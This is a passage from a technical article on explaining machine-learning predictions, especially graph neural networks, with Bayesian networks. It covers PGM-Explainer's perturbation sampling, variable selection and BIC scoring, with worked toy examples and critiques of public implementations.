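# Explaining machine-learning predictions with Bayesian networks and dynamic Bayesian networks

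## What is being explained, and what a Bayesian network is

A Bayesian network is a directed graph over random variables, with a table of probabilities for each variable. It is usually used to represent an uncertain domain, such as a disease and its symptoms. More recent work uses it to explain the predictions of other models, mostly neural networks, whose inner workings are too complicated to read. A program called an explainer alters the input many times, records how the model responds, and fits a small Bayesian network to those records. The fitted network shows which parts of the input the prediction depended on, and in what combinations. *PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) develops this method for neural networks that take graphs as input, and *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2020) develops it for predictive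 models in general. A dynamic Bayesian network is a Bayesian network whose variables repeat at every time step, which suits it to explaining models that process sequences.

### One prediction and the inputs behind it

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It got 94% of held-out posts right, but this accuracy did not reveal that one of its predictions rested on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" happened to occur in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

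The question is which inputs a single prediction depended on. We call the model that made the prediction the explained model. Vu and Thai assume black-box access to it, meaning that the explainer can query it repeatedly but cannot see its weights, gradients or activations. This keeps the method general, but it also limits the evidence to pairs of inputs and outputs.

Ribeiro and colleagues answered the question with a local surrogate, a simple model fitted to the explained model's responses near one input. Their method, LIME, first turns the input into a row of switches. A switch set to 1 keeps a word of the text (or a patch of the image), and 0 removes it. LIME then draws many settings of the switches, queries the explained model $f$ on each, and fits a surrogate $g$ that minimises

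$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $z'$ is a setting of the switches and $z$ is the altered input it produces. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ moves away from the original input $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated surrogates. The surrogate only has to match the model near $x$, so an input variable that matters a lot to the model overall may not matter near $x$, and vice versa.

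LIME's surrogate is linear, and it has company. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all use an explanation of the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i,$$

which they called additive feature attribution: each input gets one score $\phi_i$, and the scores add up. They also proved that only one set of scores satisfies three conditions at once. The scores must sum to the model's actual output, an absent input must score zero, and an input whose contribution grows must not lose score. The solution is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. To compute it, add the inputs one at a time in every possible order, note how much the output changes when input $i$ arrives, and average. Their method, SHAP, estimates these values.

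We can compare three models that each take two inputs. The first returns 1 only if both inputs are present (an AND), the second returns 1 if at least one is present (an OR), and the third returns the average of the two.

| Inputs present | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley score of each input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

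In the AND, the first input changes nothing if it is added first and raises the output from 0 to 1 if it is added second, so its average contribution is 0.5. In the OR, it raises the output from 0 to 1 if added first and changes nothing if added second, so the average is again 0.5. A reader who has only the scores can't tell whether removing one input would reduce the output to 0, leave it at 1, or halve it.

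A linear fit in the style of LIME has a similar limitation. With equal weights on all four rows, least squares gives a slope of 0.5 per input for all three models, and only the intercept differs. Weighting the rows near "both present" heavily distinguishes the models, since the slopes then approach 1 for the AND and 0 for the OR. But the surrogate for the AND is then close to $z'_1 + z'_2 - 1$, which predicts −1 when both inputs are missing. No choice of weights can make the linear fit exact, because no plane passes through all four points of an AND.

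This matters less if the user only wants a list of inputs, because the additive scores did pick out the right two. But the scores don't show how those inputs combine. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a linear explanation may not be faithful where the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest estimating and reporting the misfit. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes Tree SHAP, an extension of SHAP for tree-based models that estimates an interaction index as well as single scores. Vu and Thai instead use Bayesian networks as surrogates. A Bayesian network can show that one input determines the prediction only when another input takes a certain value, which no linear function can express. However, Bayesian networks are harder to read. Ribeiro and colleagues had already remarked that machine-learning practitioners may manage to interpret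 small ones, while laypeople may be happier with a few weighted features.

### Graph neural networks and their temporal cousins

Much of the work on Bayesian-network explanations concerns graph neural networks (GNNs), whose input is a graph, such as accounts that rate each other or roads that meet at junctions. Each node starts with some numbers, called its features, which each layer of the network revises. *GNNExplainer* (2019) breaks a layer into three computations. The layer forms a message for each pair of neighbours from their current numbers (MSG), combines the messages that reach each node (AGG), and merges the result with the node's own numbers (UPDATE).

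In this example, three nodes in a row, u – v – w, have the features 2, 0 and 4. The message is the neighbour's number unchanged and the aggregation is the mean, the two choices that *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives for the graph convolutional network, a common architecture. The update averages the node's own number with the aggregated one. In the first layer, v has an own value of 0 and neighbours with mean 3, so it moves to 1.5, while u moves to 1 and w to 2. After a second layer, u becomes (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25. If w had started at 0 instead of 4, u would have ended at 0.75. The feature of w therefore affects u although no edge joins them, but only after two layers. In general, a node's prediction in a GNN with $L$ layers can depend only on nodes up to $L$ steps away.

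Real GNNs also apply learned weights and a non-linear function in each update. Vu and Thai object to additive explanations mainly because the layers mix the nodes' features non-linearly, so the effect of one node can depend on another. They show that a simple gradient-based explainer is additive in Lundberg and Lee's sense. They show the same for GNNExplainer, but only after forbidding the fractional edge weights it normally uses.

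An explanation may target the label of one node or a label for the whole graph. For a whole-graph label, a readout function such as a sum or a mean pools the final node values into one representation (Hua, Luan and colleagues, 2022, *Graph Neural Networks Intersect Probabilistic Graphical Models*).

A temporal graph neural network (TGNN) adds memory. He, Vu and colleagues (2022), in *An Explainer for Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, describe it as a GNN joined to a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. With $G$ the graph, $X_i$ the features at step $i$ and $H_i$ the hidden state carried over from earlier steps, the computation for a window of $T$ steps that begins at step $t$ is

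$$H_{i+1} = \bar\Phi(G; X_i; H_i), \qquad Y = \bar\Phi(G; X_{t+T-1}; H_{t+T-1}).$$

This form of TGNN takes in snapshots at regular steps. *GRExplainer* (2025) distinguishes it from the event-based form, which processes a stream of time-stamped events. The prediction $Y$ uses the latest features directly and everything older through the hidden state. This complicates explanation, as road traffic shows. When traffic flows freely, conditions upstream affect the roads downstream, but in a jam the queue spreads upstream and the direction of influence reverses. A good explanation of a forecast at noon may therefore be wrong for a forecast at six.

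### The Bayesian network

Most of what follows uses one example, a toy model with four inputs, A, B, C and D. Perturbing an input means replacing its value with an uninformative one. Perturbing A flips the model's prediction, and so does perturbing B and C together. Perturbing only B or only C does not change the prediction, and D has no effect. Each letter also names a random variable that equals 1 when the explainer perturbs that input, and T equals 1 when the prediction flips.

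Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, define a Bayesian network as a pair: a directed acyclic graph (arrows between variables, with no way to follow them back to the start) and a probability distribution that factorises along it,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = P(x_1 \mid \mathrm{pa}_1)\,P(x_2 \mid \mathrm{pa}_2)\cdots P(x_n \mid \mathrm{pa}_n),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the parents of variable $i$, the variables with an arrow into it. If the explainer decides on each perturbation independently, the toy model factorises as

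$$P(a,b,c,d,t) = P(a)\,P(b)\,P(c)\,P(d)\,P(t \mid a,b,c).$$

The graph has arrows from A, B and C into T, and no arrows to or from D. A full table over the five binary variables needs 31 free numbers. The network needs 12. Each of the four inputs needs one, and T needs eight, one for each combination of its parents' values.

Those eight numbers show directly that the effect of B depends on C, which the additive scores lost. Suppose the explainer perturbs each input with probability one half. When C is left alone, only A can flip the prediction, so it flips half the time whether or not B is perturbed. When C is perturbed, perturbing B raises the probability of a flip from one half to one. Computing such probabilities from the network is called inference, and it works by summing the factorised distribution over the variables that are neither fixed nor asked about.

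Bayesian neural networks and Bayesian linear surrogates are not Bayesian networks. A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, and its nodes are artificial neurons, not the variables of an explanation. A Bayesian linear surrogate, such as the one in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026), is LIME's linear model with a probability distribution over its coefficients. It still gives one score per input, but also reports how uncertain each score is.

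### Reading independence off the arrows

A missing arrow is a claim that some variables are independent once others are known. Three small patterns cover all the cases.

In the chain X → Y → Z, suppose X is a fair coin, Y copies X with probability 0.9, and Z copies Y with probability 0.9. Observing X = 1 raises the probability of Z = 1 from 0.5 to 0.82, because Z matches X when both copies succeed or both fail. But if Y = 1 is known, the probability of Z = 1 is 0.9 regardless of X. X and Z are therefore dependent, but they become independent given Y.

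A fork, X ← Y → Z, behaves the same way. If Y is the fair coin and X and Z each copy it with probability 0.9, the probabilities are again 0.82 without knowledge of Y and 0.9 with it. The two networks define exactly the same joint distribution, so no amount of data from these variables could settle which way the arrow between X and Y points. This is a good reason to be careful with the phrase "direct influence", which Moreira and colleagues use for an edge.

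The collider, X → Y ← Z, reverses the pattern, because X and Z are independent until Y is known and then become dependent. The toy model contains a collider at T. Consider only queries in which A is left alone, so that T = 1 only if B and C are both 1. B and C each equal 1 with probability one half, as before, and learning C alone does not change the probability that B = 1. Now suppose the prediction did not flip (T = 0). Three equally likely combinations of B and C remain, and B is 1 in one of them, so its probability of being 1 is one third. If we then learn that C was perturbed, that probability falls to zero, because the prediction would have flipped if both had been perturbed.

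Geiger and colleagues combine the three patterns into one rule, d-separation, which applies to graphs of any size. A trail is a path between two variables that can follow arrows in either direction. Given a set $L$ of known variables, a trail is active if every collider on it is in $L$ or has a descendant in $L$, and every other node along it is outside $L$. If no trail between two variables is active, $L$ d-separates them. In their example, $n_2$ has arrows to $n_3$ and $n_4$, which both have arrows to $n_5$, and $n_6$ is a descendant of $n_5$. Knowing $n_2$ separates $n_3$ from $n_4$ because it blocks the fork, and the collider at $n_5$ blocks the other trail. If $n_6$ is also known, $n_3$ and $n_4$ become dependent again, because evidence about an effect of $n_5$ opens the collider.

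The rule is sound, because every separation in the graph is an independence in every distribution that factorises along the graph. It is also complete, because any independence that the rule misses fails in at least one such distribution. A particular distribution may still well have additional independences that come from its probabilities and cannot be read from the arrows.

### The Markov blanket and the perfect map

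The target is the most important variable in an explanation. Its Markov blanket is the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes the target independent of all the others. If the graph captures the independences exactly, the blanket consists of the target's parents, its children, and the children's other parents.

The blanket includes the other parents of the target's children because of colliders. In the toy model, T's blanket consists of its parents A, B and C, and correctly excludes D. If B is the target instead, it has no parents, so its blanket consists of its only child, T, and T's other parents, A and C. Both are independent of B when T is unknown. But to infer from a flipped prediction whether B was perturbed, an observer also has to know whether A was, since perturbing A alone would account for the flip. An explanation that contains the target's blanket has all the statistical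 information about the target that the recorded variables can provide.

A network is a perfect map of a distribution if its graph captures the independences exactly, meaning that it implies every independence that holds in the distribution and no others. Many authors call this condition faithfulness. It differs from the faithfulness that Ribeiro and colleagues ask of an explanation, because a network can meet it and still be a poor account of the explained model. The graph of the toy model is a perfect map, provided that the explainer perturbs each input sometimes but not always.

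Not every distribution has a perfect map. Suppose that the explainer perturbs B and C independently, each with probability one half, and that the prediction flips when exactly one of them is perturbed. Then B and T are independent, since a flip is equally likely whether or not B is perturbed. The same holds for C and T. Because every pair of variables is independent, and variables joined by an arrow are never d-separated, a perfect map can't have any arrows. But a graph without arrows implies that all three variables are jointly independent, which is false because B and C together determine T. Vu and Thai acknowledge that some distributions lack a perfect map, and they prove their guarantees only for those that have one. Their proofs can't show whether the responses of a real neural network meet this condition.

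### What PGM-Explainer optimises

With these pieces Vu and Thai can state what they are looking for. Given an explained model $\Phi$ and a target prediction $t$, the explanation is the Bayesian network $\mathcal{B}^*$ that solves

$$\arg\max_{\mathcal{B}\in\mathcal{E}} R_{\Phi,t}(\mathcal{B}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{B})| \le M, \quad \mathbf{t}\in\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{B}).$$

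$\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all Bayesian networks, and $\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{B})$ is the set of variables in the network $\mathcal{B}$. $R_{\Phi,t}$ measures how well the network fits the recorded responses. Vu and Thai use the BIC score, which rewards likelihood and penalizes each extra parameter. The first constraint limits the network to $M$ variables so that a person can understand it. The second requires the target to be one of those variables, since a network could otherwise fit the inputs well but leave out the prediction. He et al. use the same objective for temporal models.

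The problem is similar to LIME's, with Bayesian networks in place of linear functions and the cap $M$ partly replacing $\Omega$. Unlike LIME's objective, this one does not give more weight to samples near the original input, so whether the explanation is local depends on how the explainer generates the samples.

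## Perturbing the input and recording the responses

PGM-Explainer begins by building a table of perturbation data, and everything it later reports about the explained model comes from that table. To make one row, Vu and Thai start from the original graph and a fixed probability $p$ between 0 and 1:

1. For each node $v$, draw a bit $s_v$ that equals 1 with probability $p$.
2. Wherever $s_v = 1$, replace the features of $v$ with their mean over all nodes. The edges stay as they are.
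3. Run the explained model on the altered graph, written $G(\mathbf{s})$.
4. Record the bits, and record whether the prediction differs significantly from the original one.

The explainer repeats this $n$ times with fresh bits. Because it alters only features, the table can't show which edges carried a node's influence.

In the toy model, where A alone or B and C together flip the prediction, let $p$ now be 0.2 instead of one half. Five of the sixteen possible rows are:

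| A | B | C | D | T | Probability of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4096 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1024 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1024 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1024 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0256 |

The prediction stays the same only if the explainer leaves A alone (probability 0.8) and does not perturb B and C together (probability 0.96). The probability of a flip is therefore

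$$P(T=1) = 1-(1-p)(1-p^2) = 1 - 0.8\times 0.96 = 0.232.$$

Perturbing A raises the probability that the prediction flips to 1. If the explainer perturbs B, the prediction stays the same only when both A and C are left alone, so the probability of a flip is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. If it leaves B alone, only perturbing A can cause a flip, and the probability is 0.2. The difference between 0.36 and 0.2 is the evidence that B matters. For D, the probability is 0.232 whether or not the explainer perturbs it.

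Evidence that B works only together with C is scarcer. It comes from the rows where B and C are both 1 and A is 0. These rows have a total probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, so a table of 1,000 rows contains about 32 of them.

### Two ways to fill in a row

The toy table uses the encoding for graph classification, where the model makes one prediction for the whole graph. Each node has one column for its bit $s_v$, and the target has another. For a graph with $|V|$ nodes, the table has $n$ rows and $|V|+1$ columns.

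In node classification the model returns a prediction for every node at once, so each query produces a response at every node. Vu and Thai record two bits per node,

$$\mathbf{v} = \{\,s_v,\; I(\Phi(G(\mathbf{s}))_v)\,\},$$

where $I$ equals 1 if the prediction at $v$ itself differs significantly from the original one. The target is one of the nodes and needs no extra column. *pgm_explainer.py*, a public script for this version of the method, packs the two bits into the number $10s + c + 1$, with $c$ for the second bit, so a node variable takes the values 1, 2, 11 or 12.

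The first bit relates to the node's effect on the predictions, and the second to the effect of the whole perturbation on the node. Storing both in one variable makes a dependence between two nodes harder to interpret. For example, if three nodes are connected in a row, u – v – w, and all three predictions change exactly when the explainer perturbs v, then the second bits of u and w always agree. The two variables are therefore strongly dependent, although perturbing u or w changes no predictions. If w is the target, a simple test of dependence would count u as relevant. A later step can still remove u, but only by conditioning on v, which makes the dependence disappear.

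### Which nodes, and how many queries

In a GNN, influence travels at most one step per layer. Vu and Thai therefore record only the target and its $L$-hop neighbours, the nodes within $L$ steps of it, where $L$ is the number of layers. If the target sits at one end of a row of ten nodes and the GNN has three layers, the table needs columns for only the target and the next three nodes, because the other six can't affect the target. In denser graphs, fewer nodes can be left out, and a neighbourhood may still contain thousands. For graph classification, none can be left out, because every node can affect the prediction.

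Vu and Thai ran the explainer on six synthetic data sets, two networks of Bitcoin traders and one set of handwritten digits. Each synthetic graph is a large base graph with many copies of a small pattern, called a motif, attached, and the GNN predicts each node's role. Each digit image becomes a graph whose nodes are superpixels, small regions of similar intensity.

| Data | Node features | Queries ($n$) |
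|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 1, 3 and 6 | Constant | 800 |
| Synthetic 2 | Generated from the labels | 800 |
| Synthetic 4 | Constant | 1,600 |
| Synthetic 5 | Constant | 4,000 |
| Bitcoin-Alpha, Bitcoin-OTC | An account's outgoing ratings | 1,000 |
| MNIST superpixels | Intensity and location | 400 |

The sample size depends on more than the size of the motif. Sets 3 and 5 both use nine-node grids, but set 5 took five times as many queries.

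A neighbourhood of 20 nodes allows $2^{20}$ settings of the bits, about a million, so 800 queries cover less than 0.1% of them. That is still enough to detect a node that acts alone, because at $p = 0.2$ it is perturbed in about 160 rows. Combinations are harder to detect because they appear in fewer rows. In the toy model, 400 queries would yield about 13 rows in which B and C flip the prediction without A, and 4,000 would yield about 128. A combination of three nodes would appear one-fifth as often.

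### What the probabilities describe

The value 0.232 depends on $p$, which the explainer chose, so it doesn't describe the model's subject matter or measure the model's uncertainty. With $p = 0.5$, the same model's output would flip in 62.5% of queries. With mean replacement, if the explained model always gives the same output for the same input, T is certain once all the bits are known. The figure for B, 0.36, falls between 0 and 1 only because it averages over what the explainer did to A and C.

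In graph classification we can write down the distribution behind the table exactly:

$$P(\mathbf{s},t) = P(t\mid \mathbf{s})\prod_{v} p^{s_v}(1-p)^{1-s_v}.$$

The bits in the product are independent by design, whatever the relations between the nodes in the original data. Two neighbouring road junctions may become congested together every morning, but the explainer perturbs each of them with its own draw, so the table does not show that correlation. Every real dependence is in the first factor, the target's probability table.

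An arrow between two inputs in a network fitted to such data therefore does not show that the inputs are related in the world. It may come from chance, because B and C will rarely look perfectly independent in a finite table. It may also appear because the network has arrows leaving the target, since the inputs become dependent once T is known.

In node classification, the first bits are still independent, but the second bits all respond to the same perturbation, so the node variables can depend on each other as u and w did above. Those dependences come from the explained model's responses and don't describe how the nodes vary in real data. Moreira and colleagues record altered feature values instead of bits, which changes what an arrow between two inputs can mean.

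### Choosing p

Vu and Thai give no value for $p$, although the choice affects what the table can reveal. For the toy model:

| $p$ | Flip if B perturbed | Flip if B left alone | Rows per 1,000 where B and C cause the flip without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 128 |

The gap between the two middle columns equals $p(1-p)$, which is largest at one half. This favours a large $p$, but the toy model has only four inputs. In a neighbourhood of 20 nodes, $p = 0.5$ replaces ten nodes per query on average, and the perturbed graph may have little in common with the original. At $p = 0.2$ the average is four. Since PGM-Explainer weights all samples equally, only $p$ and the replacement value can keep the samples close to the original graph.

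*pgm_explainer.py* perturbs each node with probability one half, as does the version in PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph neural networks (*Source code for torch_geometric.contrib.explain.pgm_explainer*). Both default to 100 queries, fewer than Vu and Thai used in any experiment.

### Choosing the replacement value

A NeurIPS reviewer of Vu and Thai's paper questioned the choice of perturbation and asked about alternatives. The obvious ones are zeros and random values. Zeros may be far from any normal value and change the output abruptly. Random values add noise that the explainer can only average out with more queries. Using the mean avoids both problems, but it can hide important inputs. If an account in the Bitcoin data already has average ratings, replacing them with the mean barely changes it, so the account will look irrelevant even if the model relies on it heavily.

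By default, the two public implementations instead replace each feature with a random 0 or 1. If a node has a single binary feature, this leaves the feature unchanged half the time, although the table records a perturbation. In the toy model with $p = 0.2$, the probability of a flip would then be 0.145 with B perturbed and 0.1 without, rather than 0.36 and 0.2. The explainer would need far more rows to detect B's effect.

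PyTorch Geometric also offers a "mean" option, which takes a single average over all nodes and all selected features. If the nodes average 40 in one feature and 40,000 in another, a perturbed node gets 20,020 for both. When the features are in ordinary memory rather than on a graphics card, *pgm_explainer.py* overwrites them in place, so a node altered in one query stays altered in later ones, even when the recorded row marks it as untouched. PyTorch Geometric avoids this by making a fresh copy for each query.

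### Choosing what counts as a change

Vu and Thai require a "significant" difference in the prediction but give no threshold. In node classification, both implementations count a change only when the probability of the target's class falls by more than 0.1. A change can therefore count without flipping the label, as when the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.84. In a two-class problem, a fall from 0.55 to 0.46 flips the label but is too small to count.

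Both implementations also apply this test to the neighbours, using the target's class. If a neighbour's probability for that class starts at 0.1 or less, it can't fall by more than 0.1, so the neighbour's second bit is always 0, even if its own predicted class changes. Vu and Thai's formula doesn't describe this behaviour.

For graph classification, PyTorch Geometric ranks the queries by how far the probability of the predicted class fell and marks the top eighth as changed, rather than using a fixed threshold. The share of queries marked as changed is therefore the same for every model, including one that ignores its input. Suppose the toy model's flips all produce the same fall, and $p$ is one half. Then 62.5% of queries flip the prediction, but the code marks only 12.5% of all queries, chosen arbitrarily from those flips. The probability of a marked change is 0.15 when B is perturbed and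 0.1 when it is not, while the true probabilities of a flip are 0.75 and 0.5. A ranking makes more sense for a model whose output declines gradually, because it picks out the perturbations that lowered the probability most.

### A puzzle about constant features

Five of the six synthetic data sets have constant node features, according to Vu and Thai's list of parameters, so the GNN has to infer a node's role from the edges. The mean over nodes then equals the value each node already has, and replacing a node's features with it changes nothing. No query could alter any prediction, every second bit would be 0, and the table would consist of random draws without any information about the model.

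Vu and Thai nevertheless report accuracies between 0.878 and 0.965 on these five sets, measured by whether the explainer picked nodes from the target's motif. It is hard to see how an empty table could lead to such results. A misprint in the list is unlikely, because Vu and Thai (2023), in *On the Limit of Explaining Black-box Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, again give constant features for the four of these sets that they reuse. There they test GNNExplainer, which can alter edges as well as features, so constant features need not cause the same problem.

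Both implementations perturb features with random zeros and ones by default, which does change constant features. Comments in the PyTorch Geometric version refer to an "original code" that it adapts. So the node-classification experiments probably used random values too, and the description of mean replacement probably applies only to some of the other experiments. Vu and Thai mention that they implemented several perturbation schemes, but they name the mean as the one used in the paper. Anyone who follows that description on these data sets should expect the method to fail.

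### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

Random replacement raises another difficulty when the GNN was trained on constant features. Its training data contained no nodes with different features, so every query that perturbs a node gives the model a kind of input it was not trained on.

Mean replacement can cause the same problem on other data. A superpixel's features include its location, so replacing all of them with the mean gives every perturbed superpixel the same location and intensity, and no handwritten digit produces such a graph. Categorical features cause a similar problem. If a feature is 1 for one type of node and 0 for all others, its mean is a fraction that no real node has.

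A prediction can flip for two reasons. It may have depended on the information that the explainer removed, or the unusual replacement values may have caused the flip. A second model could ignore B and C on all realistic inputs but flip its prediction when both hold the replacement value. Its perturbation data would match the toy model's in every row. Any network fitted to that data would show B and C as joint causes of the prediction, and more queries of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two models.

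Replacement values that fit the rest of the graph would reduce the problem, but choosing them requires knowing which inputs are realistic, and black-box access to the explained model doesn't provide this. A smaller $p$ helps somewhat, since altering fewer nodes usually keeps the graph more realistic, but it also produces fewer of the combinations that a Bayesian network is supposed to reveal.

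## Selecting the variables and learning the network

A table of perturbation data can have thousands of columns, and no program can search every Bayesian network over that many variables. Four variables allow 543 directed acyclic graphs, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. PGM-Explainer therefore discards the columns that look unrelated to the target, then learns a network from the rest.

### Why PGM-Explainer tests variables in pairs

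The columns to keep are those in the target's Markov blanket, because the others add nothing once the blanket is known. Margaritis and Thrun, in *Bayesian Network Induction via Local Neighborhoods*, gave an algorithm for finding the blanket, called Grow-Shrink. It starts with an empty set $S$ and has two phases:

1. Grow: while some variable outside $S$ depends on the target given $S$, add it to $S$.
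2. Shrink: while some variable in $S$ is independent of the target given the rest of $S$, remove it.

Each of these checks is a conditional test. To test whether B and T are dependent given A and C, the algorithm splits the table into four parts, one for each combination of their values, and looks for a dependence within each part. With $m$ binary conditioning variables there are $2^m$ parts, so five variables would split a table of 800 rows into 32 parts with 25 rows each on average. In node classification, where each variable can take four values, five variables would give 1,024 parts, which is more than the number of rows.

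Vu and Thai reject Grow-Shrink because, they say, the number of conditional tests can be exponential in the number of variables, and the risk of admitting a wrong variable rises quickly with the size of the conditioning set. The second objection is stronger. A conditional test splits the data into parts and finds a dependence if any part shows it, so more parts mean more chances of a false alarm. Margaritis and Thrun agree that their blankets tend to include too many variables. Against the first objection, they report that the number of conditional tests grows only linearly with the number of variables, and that each test takes a single pass over the data. The number becomes exponential only if each part of a split counts as a separate test.

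At this stage, PGM-Explainer looks for a set of variables that is sure to contain the Markov blanket but may also contain others. It can find this set by testing variables two at a time, without conditional tests.

### The two selection theorems

Let $S(v)$ be the set of variables that are dependent on $v$ when nothing else is known, including $v$ itself. Vu and Thai's Theorem 1 assumes that the distribution has a perfect map, a network whose graph captures its independences exactly. The blanket of any target $t$ then satisfies

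$$\mathrm{MB}(t) \subseteq \bigcup_{v \in S(t)} S(v).$$

In words, collect everything that depends on the target, then everything that depends on any of those variables.

The proof covers the three kinds of variable in a blanket. In a perfect map, two variables joined by an arrow are always dependent, so the parents and children of $t$ are in $S(t)$. The third kind, another parent of one of $t$'s children, may be independent of $t$, but it is dependent on that child. Since the child is in $S(t)$, the second round of collecting adds the other parent.

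We can check this on the toy model, in which the prediction flips if the explainer perturbs A, or both B and C. Suppose the target is B instead of T. B's blanket is T, A and C. T is the only other variable that depends on B, so the first round of tests gives $S(B)$ = {B, T}, which misses A and C. The second round adds $S(T)$ = {A, B, C, T}, so the union contains the whole blanket.

Theorem 2 covers targets without children, whose blanket consists only of their parents. Each parent has an arrow into $t$, so $\mathrm{MB}(t) \subseteq S(t)$ and one round of tests is enough. For 20 variables this takes 19 tests, while Theorem 1 may need all 190 pairs. For 1,000 variables it takes 999 tests, compared with up to 499,500. Testing all pairs also gives a candidate set for every variable in the table, which Vu and Thai use to explain many nodes' predictions at once.

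Whether the target has children depends on how the explainer fills in the table. *HENCE-X* (Lv, Zhang and Chen, 2023), a later explainer that also uses Bayesian networks, gives the prediction its own variable and argues that this variable can't have children because the model's output does not affect its input. The same argument applies to PGM-Explainer in graph classification, but not in node classification, where the target's variable also records whether the explainer perturbed the target node. Perturbing that node can change its neighbours' predictions, so the neighbours' variables may well be children of the target's variable, in which case only Theorem 1 applies.

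### How many rows the tests need

The theorems concern true dependences, but an explainer has to detect them in a finite table. A common method is the chi-square test, which compares the observed count $O$ in each cell with the count $E$ that independence would predict:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}.$$

For two binary variables, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose a table of 1,000 rows matches the toy model's probabilities exactly, with each input perturbed with probability 0.2. The counts for B are:

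| | Prediction flips | Prediction stays |
|---|---|---|
| B perturbed | 72 (46.4 if independent) | 128 (153.6) |
| B left alone | 160 (185.6) | 640 (614.4) |

The statistic is about 23 for B, which leaves little doubt that B matters, and about 828 for A. Both values are proportional to the number of rows, so with 100 rows A still has about 83, but B has only 2.3, which is not significant. The counts vary from table to table, so roughly a third of 100-row tables would still show a significant effect of B. The explainer needs about 340 rows to detect the effect in 80% of tables.

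The pairwise test of B is weak here because A causes most of the flips, regardless of B. Grow-Shrink would do better on the same 100 rows. After adding A, it tests B on the roughly 80 rows where A was not perturbed. About three of those rows contain a flip, all with B perturbed, which gives a statistic of about 13. The chi-square approximation is poor with so few flips, but the probability of three flips all falling in rows with B perturbed by chance is only 0.8%. Vu and Thai's argument that small samples favour pairwise tests holds when the conditioning set is large, but it can be wrong when conditioning on one strong variable would remove most of the noise.

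Whether B passes also depends on $p$. If the explainer perturbs each input with probability one half, B's statistic over 100 rows is 6.7, which is high enough to pass.

A low threshold would catch more weak variables, but also more irrelevant ones. At the 5% level, about 50 of 1,000 irrelevant nodes pass by chance. To limit these, Vu and Thai rank the nodes that pass by the strength of their dependence on the target and keep only the top $M$. In the 1,000-row table, B's value of 23 would almost certainly rank above all the chance results. In the 100-row table, about 13% of irrelevant nodes would score higher than B.

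This ranking also undermines Theorem 1, which requires a second round of tests to find the other parents of the target's children. Those parents may be independent of the target, in which case they rank near the bottom and the cut removes them first. With B as the target, for example, the ranking would not distinguish A and C from irrelevant nodes. Neither theorem guarantees anything about the set that remains after the cut.

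Lv and colleagues object instead that PGM-Explainer may select nodes that aren't connected to each other in the input graph, although a GNN passes messages only along edges. Their own search moves through the graph so that the selected nodes stay connected. A disconnected selection isn't necessarily an error, though. PGM-Explainer perturbs only features, so it can leave out a node that relays messages from further away but whose own features have no effect on the prediction.

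### A version that stops after the tests

The implementation in PyTorch Geometric runs pairwise chi-square tests at the 5% level and returns the selected nodes and their p-values. It doesn't learn a Bayesian network. According to a comment in the code, the original program called a structure-learning routine at this point, but the new version omits it because "it does nothing". Users therefore get a list of nodes much like the output of an additive method, without the information about combinations that motivated the use of Bayesian networks.

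For graph classification, its selection step also appears to have a bug. The code runs two rounds of queries, the first of which is meant to pick a few candidate nodes, by default one in twenty. It should compare each node's column with the prediction's column, but it uses the predicted class label as the column number. If the model predicts class 3, for example, the code compares every node with node 3. The explainer perturbs nodes independently, so apart from node 3, which depends on itself, the candidates are close to random. The second round uses the right column but perturbs only the candidates, so in a graph of 60 nodes the final explanation is based on just those three candidates.

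### The BIC score

After selection, PGM-Explainer looks for the network $\mathcal{B}$ with the highest BIC score on the remaining columns:

$$\mathrm{score}(\mathcal{B}) = \ell(\hat\theta_{\mathcal{B}}) - \frac{\log n}{2}\,\mathrm{Dim}[\mathcal{B}].$$

Here $\ell(\hat\theta_{\mathcal{B}})$ is the log-likelihood of the data under the best-fitting probability tables for that graph, $n$ is the number of rows, and $\mathrm{Dim}[\mathcal{B}]$ is the number of free parameters. Likelihood alone would favour overly complex graphs, since adding an arrow never worsens the best fit. The penalty comes from approximating the probability of the data given the graph, averaged over possible parameter values.

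The log-likelihood splits into one part per variable:

$$\ell(\hat\theta_{\mathcal{B}}) = n\sum_v I(v;\mathrm{Pa}(v)) - n\sum_v H(v).$$

The entropy $H(v)$ measures how uncertain $v$ is, and the mutual information $I(v;\mathrm{Pa}(v))$ measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once the parents of $v$ are known. The second sum is the same for every graph, so only the mutual information matters for the comparison. If T has $k$ binary parents and there are no other arrows, the gain over a graph without arrows is

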